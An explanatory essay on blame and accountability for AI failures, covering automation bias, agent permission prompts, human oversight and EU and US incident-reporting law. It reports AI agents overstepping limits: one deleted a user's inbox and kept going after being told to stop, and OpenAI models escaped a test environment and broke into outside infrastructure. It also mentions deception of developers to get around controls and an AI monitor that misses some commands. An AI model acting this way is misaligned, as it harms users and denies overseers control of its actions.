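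OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches over experts' concerns even when the metrics looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to announce the known limitations of smaller updates. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

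OpenAI's promise to act on experts' concerns could matter in a later dispute. A manager who preferred the figures to the testers' impressions in April 2025 broke no stated rule, but one who did so a year later would have had to explain why the promise didn't apply.

### Can a passed test become a shield?

Critics worry that tests will protect companies from blame. Once a benchmark score decides whether a product can be sold, developers have a reason to train for the benchmark, and everyone involved can point to the score when something goes wrong. If a bank's model fails, for example, the developer can say that the model passed the test, the bank can say that it bought a model that had passed, and the tester can say that it only promised to run the test. The user trial of GPT-4o had a similar effect inside OpenAI, where good results gave managers a reason to set aside a warning they found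 hard to measure.

A negligence claim depends on a standard of care, but without agreed tests there may be no way to say what a careful developer should have done. After an accident, someone can always think of one more test that would have caught the fault. Even a careful company can't know when it has tested enough, and a careless one can hire an expert to testify that its tests were adequate. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's could help. Gray Swan's tracker now includes a sycophancy benchmark, so a developer who skipped such a test would find it harder to argue that nobody had thought of it.

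Under the reasoning of a 1932 US appeals court ruling, *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be at fault even if it ran every test that its competitors ran. The case concerned two tugs that lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not provide radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

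It therefore seems best to treat passes and failures differently. Failing an agreed test, or skipping it without good reason, should count heavily against whoever released the system. Passing should count in their favour only for the kind of failure the test measured and for users like those in the test. The bank's 94% would then be some defence against a complaint from a customer with a steady salary, but none against the builder's complaint. European law gives certain standards more weight by presuming that a system that meets them complies with the rules they cover.

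Passing a test should also count for less once a company learns that the test was wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish the failure rates they expect before a release and the rates they find afterwards. If a company predicts two failures per 100,000 conversations and then counts 35, its managers know that the risk is much greater than the one they approved. Leaving the system online after that is a new decision, and the company should record who made it.

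## Do explanations and controls make users responsible, or only easier to blame?

Since tests cannot rule out every failure, organisations often rely on a person to catch the rest. For example, a loan officer checks a chatbot's recommendation, a driver watches the road, or an analyst approves an agent's commands. That person is easy to blame after a failure, but the interface strongly affects how much they knew and could control.

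### What each person needs

Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with an agent that processes mortgage applications under a loan officer's supervision. The officer, the applicants and the bank's auditors need different things from it.

| Who | Feature | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Status display | Knowledge of what the agent is doing now |
| Loan officer | Preview | Knowledge of what an action will do, while there is still time to refuse it |
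| Loan officer | Override or stop button | Control over an action before or while it happens |
| Loan officer | Undo | Control afterwards, if the action is reversible |
| Applicant | Reasons for the decision | Knowledge of what counted against the application |
| Applicant | A way to contest the decision | Some control over the final result, but not over the original mistake |
| Auditor | Searchable records | Knowledge of what the agent and the officer did across many cases |

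The officer needs both control and knowledge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. She knew what was happening but couldn't prevent it. An undo button can sometimes make up for a stop button that doesn't work, but it can't take back an email that someone has already read.

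Applicants often get their reasons as a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The bank might tell the self-employed builder that it would have approved his loan if he had earned £300 more a month. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022), supporters of such explanations want them to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

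If the agent misread the builder's bank statements, he needs to see the income figure it used, send in the right one and reach somebody who can change the decision. A counterfactual alone doesn't let him do this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that a right to human review leaves it to people to act after a decision has harmed them. Many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and a correction may come too late. It would also be wrong to hold the builder responsible for the misreading just because he didn't appeal.

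An applicant sees only one decision, but an auditor who can search all the decisions might discover that the agent misreads the income of most self-employed people, or that the officer approved 300 of its recommendations in one afternoon.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

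The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the instruments in front of them showed the instructions were wrong. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89. So even if a bank is right to introduce such an aid, it could be wrong to count on its staff to notice the aid's mistakes.

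Experts have the same difficulty. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell people that they will have to answer for their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance. In that experiment, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with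 an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. BrainFacts reports that reminding users of an AI hiring tool that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

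Accountability may help most when people have a quick way to check the machine, as Skitka's students did with their gauges. Someone who reads a job applicant's score has no such check. A company that puts "you are responsible for the final decision" at the bottom of the screen makes its staff easier to blame, but perhaps no better at finding mistakes.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

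The experiments Green reviews suggest that an explanation usually won't help a loan officer notice when the agent has gone wrong. Explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, and in some experiments they made people trust recommendations more even when these were wrong. In one, trust rose even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people how a simple model estimated apartment prices, which made them worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes.

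An explanation can make a mistake look carefully reasoned, and it takes up attention that a person might have given to the case. A language model's written reasons may also not be the ones that produced its answer. An explanation seems most useful when it contains something that a person can check elsewhere. The officer can't check "Income was the most important factor", but if the agent displays "income used: £6,000 a month" next to the builder's bank statements, the officer can see at once that the agent has mistaken the builder's best month for a typical one.

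Green also mentions a promising technique in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. This can improve the final decision, but it takes time. A bank that bought the agent to process applications faster may not want the delay.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many programming agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of these requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the longer plans that the agent asked them to approve.

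An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to find out whether users notice them.

A research firm working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 got past both.

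Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work, though the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. Auto mode also looks weaker in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

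Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, such as emails and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an AI model review the actions. A third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

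The rules gave the weakest protection. The 35 people in the third group, who wrote rules, faced a total of 245 unwanted actions, and 148 (60%) went ahead. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who judged every action separately. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions themselves. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules protected people least. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

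The audit trail would contain the same approval whether a user in the third group had studied the request or clicked without reading it. Either way, the user looks fully responsible on paper, having written the rules and then approved the action.

People caught far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, probably in part because more than a third of the agent's actions in Yan's were unwanted. People who refuse a request every few minutes stay alert, but after 50 harmless requests in a row they expect the next to be harmless too. Users are therefore less likely to notice an agent's errors when it rarely makes them.

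For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who develop software with agents and surveyed another 115. The developers mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as its output and the changes it made, and knew less about what it did out of view. How closely they checked its work depended on the task's risk and importance, their trust in the agent, and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may only be approving out of fatigue.

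Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A user who does this on a system with live customer data can't easily plead ignorance later. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, excuses people who were badly informed unless they prevented better information from reaching them. But a designer whose system produces hundreds of nearly identical permission requests a day has given users a strong reason to switch the checks off, and shares the responsibility when they do.

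### How observers divide the blame

If people often can't catch a machine's mistakes, others might blame them less for missing one. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested this with stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the most important stories, a main driver heads for the pedestrian and a second driver, who is supposed to correct such mistakes, does nothing. Each driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

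In an experiment with 786 participants, a machine that was driving received a blame score of 68 when another machine supervised it and 57 when a human did, although it behaved identically in both cases. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, the human's score was about 17 points higher. When only one of them made a mistake, that one got most of the blame, whether human or machine.

The gap between human and machine varied a lot. Among people who read realistic newspaper articles, it was about 11 points in a group of 375 and only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same each time, but a real jury can't be assumed to show a 17-point gap. Awad and colleagues also note that people hear about real crashes along with more emotional detail and other people's opinions. They worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers when a driver has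 also made a mistake, and suggest that national safety rules may have to make up for this.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied whether people blame a driver less when the driver could hardly have reacted. Each of 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car drives itself for a long time, suddenly signals the driver to take over, and crashes when the driver does not. The driver was either attentive, distracted by the car's entertainment system or lost in thought.

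On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to intervene, but blamed them about ten points more than attentive drivers. A driver whose mind had wandered got about as much blame as one who had chosen to use the screen.

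The participants' view of the driver who used the screen has some merit, because that driver knowingly took a risk, like the driver who knows she has epilepsy and sets out anyway. But people's minds wander involuntarily during long, monotonous supervision, so it is hard to justify blaming the manufacturer so much less when its design depends on such supervision.

### Can an explanation create a scapegoat?

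Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can add to this unfairness. They criticize explanations that software produces after a decision, when the model itself is too complicated to follow.

A system that explains its decisions seems to give reasons, and people blame others largely for acting on bad reasons. An explanation may therefore make the system look blameworthy and draw attention away from its developers. It can also suggest that the people affected by a decision could have changed it. If a bank tells an applicant that she didn't have enough collateral, it seems to be telling her what to do next time, but she may have no way of getting more. The explanation gives her no control over the algorithm, yet it makes the rejection look partly like her own fault.

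Developers also choose which explanation people see, so a developer who wants to avoid blame could emphasise the system's reasons or the applicant's choices and leave out the decision to use a crude measure of income. Lima and colleagues add that victims of discrimination at work in the United States already have to prove it. Explanations that supposedly help them do so could become a reason to leave that task to people who neither control nor understand the algorithm.

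The evidence for this argument is uneven. In several experiments that Lima and colleagues cite, people blamed AI systems for harm, sometimes about as much as they blamed humans. But Lima and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning for the claim that observers will blame an applicant because he received an explanation. Explanations can also help the applicant. If the bank tells the builder which income figure it used, he can show that the figure was wrong, and the bank then gets the blame. Whether an explanation helps him or makes him a scapegoat depends largely on whether he can use it to get the decision changed.

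Lima and colleagues would keep explanations, but they want developers to ask early on whether a system needs them, to prefer models that people can follow directly, and to test explanations with the people who will receive them. They also call for binding regulation, because they doubt that developers will accept enough responsibility voluntarily. The experiment with apartment prices is a reason for caution about simple models, which may help investigators and developers more than users.

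### Green's case against human oversight

Governments often treat a human reviewer as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". None in the last group defines the word precisely.

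Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithmic advice, but typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

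Green argues that oversight policies therefore do harm of their own. They reassure the public about algorithms that an agency should not be using, and they provide someone to blame. Detroit police once arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the technology companies also blamed the operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds him and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

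That seems right about the chief, but the detective had more control than a driver who suddenly has to take over from an automated car. The detective did not have to decide on an arrest within seconds, and ordinary police work could have exposed the mistake. Green also mentions evidence that oversight can work. Staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

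Green would let an agency use an algorithm for important decisions only after it justified the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This wouldn't prevent every failure, but it would establish beforehand who vouched for the human reviewer.

### Telling real control from a formality

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still argue that oversight is worth repairing, because the reviewers had too little authority or time, or the wrong tools. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, supports this approach by tracing automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as users. The argument is convincing only if someone checks that the repairs have worked. An investigator, or preferably the bank before anything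 goes wrong, could ask the following questions.

- Did the reviewer have information that could reveal the mistake? A loan officer needs the applicant's bank statements, because the agent's summary will contain the agent's error.
- Was there time to look at it? An officer who has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- Could the reviewer say no without suffering for it? If managers set a daily target for approvals, or question only the staff who refuse, the power to override exists mainly on paper.
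- Did a refusal prevent the harm? An agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.
- Did the reviewer know which actions were irreversible? Approving a draft email is a much smaller decision than approving its dispatch to 10,000 customers, but the two requests may look alike on the screen.

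The bank should also measure how well its reviewers perform. Some regulators have suggested that if reviewers almost never disagree with an algorithm, the decisions are in effect automatic. But Green is right that frequent disagreement does not prove good oversight. Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong. One officer overrides the five wrong ones, and another overrides five sound ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first has prevented every mistake and the second has added five more.

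The bank should therefore record separately how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. Since wrong recommendations may be rare, the bank can plant some, as Anthropic's research firm did, and make sure that approving one has no real effect. It should plant them late in a shift as well as early.

If the reviewers catch only one planted mistake in 20, the bank knows that its safeguard hardly works. The people who can redesign the screen, reduce the number of cases or stop using the agent then have a duty to act. They would have little excuse for disciplining a loan officer who misses the next real mistake. A reviewer would be much harder to excuse if they had the documents, plenty of time and a good record of catching planted mistakes, but approved an obviously bad loan without opening the file.

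## What does the law require to be recorded, and how do courts use it?

A bank that plants mistakes to test its reviewers creates evidence that could later be used against it, and some organisations would rather not have it. Lawmakers can require organisations to keep records, or let courts draw conclusions against a company that fails to produce any. The European Union (EU) does both. In the United States, much depends on what lawyers can obtain during a lawsuit.

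### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its record-keeping duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, policing and judging creditworthiness. The mortgage chatbot is probably not high-risk, because it answers questions and leaves lending decisions to loan officers. The agent that processes mortgage applications probably is, at least if it evaluates applicants' creditworthiness.

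Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and must help the provider and deployer monitor it. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list which events to record. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, contains the current wording.

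It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. Normally, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. After a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit, such a log would show who confirmed the match but not how carefully they checked it.

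Article 12 does not require logs to identify the manager who approved a release. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. The provider's technical documentation must include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and its quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The Act sets different periods for keeping these records.

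| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, as far as each controls them | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Technical documentation, including signed test reports | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Quality management documents, including the accountability framework | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

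Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can override the six-month minimum. Under a separate rule, banks must keep their logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires.

Each company must keep logs only as far as it controls them, so if the bank's agent runs on a supplier's servers and the logs stay there, the bank may have none to keep. A bank that puts its own agent into service under its own name is also the provider, and must have a written agreement with the company that supplies the model. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the bank needs to comply with the Act. A careful bank would also use it to settle who stores which logs.

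According to Osborne Clarke's text, the national authorities that supervise the market have full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can also see the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed. A harmed customer has no comparable right under these articles and depends on the authority or a court.

### Naming the people responsible

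The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, go further into who does what inside a company. Providers of the most powerful models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four roles:

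- Risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages these risks.
- Risk ownership, which means managing the risks that arise from one's own part of the business.
- Risk support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking on them.
- Risk assurance, which means independently examining whether the whole arrangement works.

A company must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information affects blame because a risk owner who could not see the test results did not know enough to be fairly blamed. The managers who withheld the results would have to explain why.

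This is close to Thompson's proposal for dealing with the problem of many hands, and it helps settle in advance who has a duty to prevent a failure. But the person with the title of risk owner may not have the power to carry out that duty. If the chief executive regularly overrules the risk owner, the framework could turn that person into a moral crumple zone, officially responsible for failures they had little power to prevent.

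### Later dates, and older systems

Most of these duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley says the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general rules, including Article 73 on serious incidents |
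| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit decisions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The table does not show that, on the most natural reading, Article 73 is already in force but applies to no system yet. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk belongs to the part of the Act that starts to apply in December 2027. A regulator could argue that providers can look up the definition now, though it would be hard to punish a company for breaking a duty that depends on a rule that does not yet apply.

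Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the bank puts its agent into service in November 2027 and never redesigns it, it may never have to meet the Act's logging requirements for that agent. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The rule gives private companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, and those systems often have the poorest records.

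### Reporting and investigating serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the bank's agent rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights. Bad mortgage advice to a self-employed builder would be harder to classify as a serious incident.

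The full text of activeMind.legal's *Article 73* tells providers to report as soon as they have established that their system caused the incident, or that it reasonably may have. It also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- Two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several EU countries.
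- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for anything else.

A provider can submit an incomplete report by the deadline and complete it later. This is sensible, given that Anthropic needed weeks to trace the three bugs that made Claude worse, even with full access to its own systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool misses a tumour and the provider wants to retrain it to see whether the error disappears. If the provider overwrites the old version, nobody can replay the case, so it must tell the authorities first, which gives them a chance to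 ask for a copy.

The rule is weaker than the one police apply at a crime scene, because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. It is also aimed at investigations, while the most urgent changes are often repairs. When people are still at risk, a company should repair the system at once, but it can usually save the old version, its settings and its logs first.

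In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on how closely an AI system must be connected to a harm before its provider has to report it. Under the draft, a system can cause harm indirectly when a person acts on its output, for example when it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft applies the but-for test, so the system would not count as a cause if the doctor would have made the same mistake anyway. The test works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, but this matters less for reporting than for blame, because a provider has to report even a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

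DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, said industry had broadly criticized the Act for leaving many terms in the definition vague or undefined. The guidance was supposed to clarify them. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, after a consultation that closed in November 2025. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The delay does little harm for now if Article 73 covers no systems yet, but companies are already designing their logs for December 2027.

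### Incidents with the most powerful models

Reporting duties already apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that have signed the code of practice accept fixed deadlines much like those in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, points out that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, but a claimant can still use the facts in the report as a lead.

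Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested these rules. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

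In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second event, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. It added that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

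The Act defines a serious incident by its result, so a model's escape may not qualify if the model is caught before it does damage. Investigators could still learn as much from that escape as from a harmful one, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report when their AI escapes, and that governments are demanding change.

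### Standards for logging

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that allow an appropriate degree of traceability, but does not specify what that means for a hiring tool or a lift. The EU leaves such details to technical standards. It formally recognises some of them as "harmonised" standards by publishing their references. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has the burden of proving otherwise.

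Two documents deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970, which was a draft international standard in 2025, describes what an AI system's event logging function should be able to do and how to structure the information. It is meant to work alongside a company's risk management, so that the riskiest events get the most attention. The other document, prEN 18229-1, is a draft (marked by "pr") from the European committees that the Commission asked to write standards for the AI Act. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

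The European committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and lawmakers cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published. The others, including the logging standard, were still in development.

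A provider can already get help with organising its management, including the accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what, but nobody has yet settled how detailed its logs must be. Until then, two providers could build very different logs in good faith. One might record every source that the mortgage agent consulted, and the other only its final recommendation. Both could claim to comply with Article 12, but only the first log would help the builder show that the agent had misread his bank statements.

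### When a European company withholds the evidence

People who suffer harm usually have to go to court to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that anyone at the company was careless, so the directive imposes a form of strict liability.

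Proving a defect in an AI system is hard without seeing its logs. Article 9 of the directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. A court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so that it can't comply by handing over millions of lines of raw data.

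If the company does not disclose relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. Suppose a diagnostic tool clears a patient's scan, and a doctor later finds a tumour that was visible on the scan. The patient shows the court both reports and asks for the tool's logs, its version history and the tests on similar tumours. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the tool was not defective. In the Horizon cases against subpostmasters, by contrast, the courts presumed that the computer system was working properly.

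The directive contains other presumptions that depend on records. A court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that ignores Article 12 could therefore lose on the question of defect because it built no log. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

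How well the system works will depend on how long companies must keep logs. A company is normally liable for ten years after it puts a product on the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. A provider that lawfully deleted the log of a scan after seven months cannot disclose it two years later, and the directive's first presumption would not help the patient because it concerns evidence that the company still has. The patient could fall back on the presumption for excessive difficulty, but would have to persuade the judge that a defect was likely. A better minimum would reflect how long the relevant harm takes to appear. Six months might be enough for a robot that can crush a hand, but it is far too short for a cancer test.

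The directive would not help the builder, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as those from an unsuitable mortgage. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers such as banks. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The builder therefore has to rely on national laws, which differ in how much evidence a claimant can get from an opponent.

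### Laws in California and New York

American states have passed laws on some of the same problems. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This does less to close the responsibility gap than it appears to, because defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator could no longer tell a Californian court that the elevator had decided by itself to leave the executive on the 34th floor, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the delay. Because a defendant cannot blame the AI's autonomy, it has to discuss what its staff knew and did, and test reports and approvals are evidence of both.

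California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Unlike the EU's definition, California's covers some behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

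New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours after they determine, or have reason to believe, that one has happened.

These reports go to state officials, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so an injured person can't simply request a copy. Both laws also focus on catastrophic risks from very large models, so a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision usually wouldn't have to be reported. In such cases, American claimants rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. A fatal car crash in Florida shows how important discovery can be.

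### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can steer and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver must stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

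McGee accepted some of the blame and settled separately with the victims' side. Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and led them to trust it too much. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was solely to blame because he was pressing the accelerator and looking for his phone.

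The most important record was a file the car created at impact, containing video and data from the moments before the crash. Within minutes, the car sent the file to Tesla's servers and then marked its own copy for deletion. Police investigators and later the victims' lawyers asked for the data, but Tesla said for years that it did not have it. The lawyers' experts obtained the car's Autopilot computer and, with the help of a hacker who specialises in Teslas, recovered the file and traces of its transfer to Tesla. The company then found its own copy and told the court that it had made an honest mistake.

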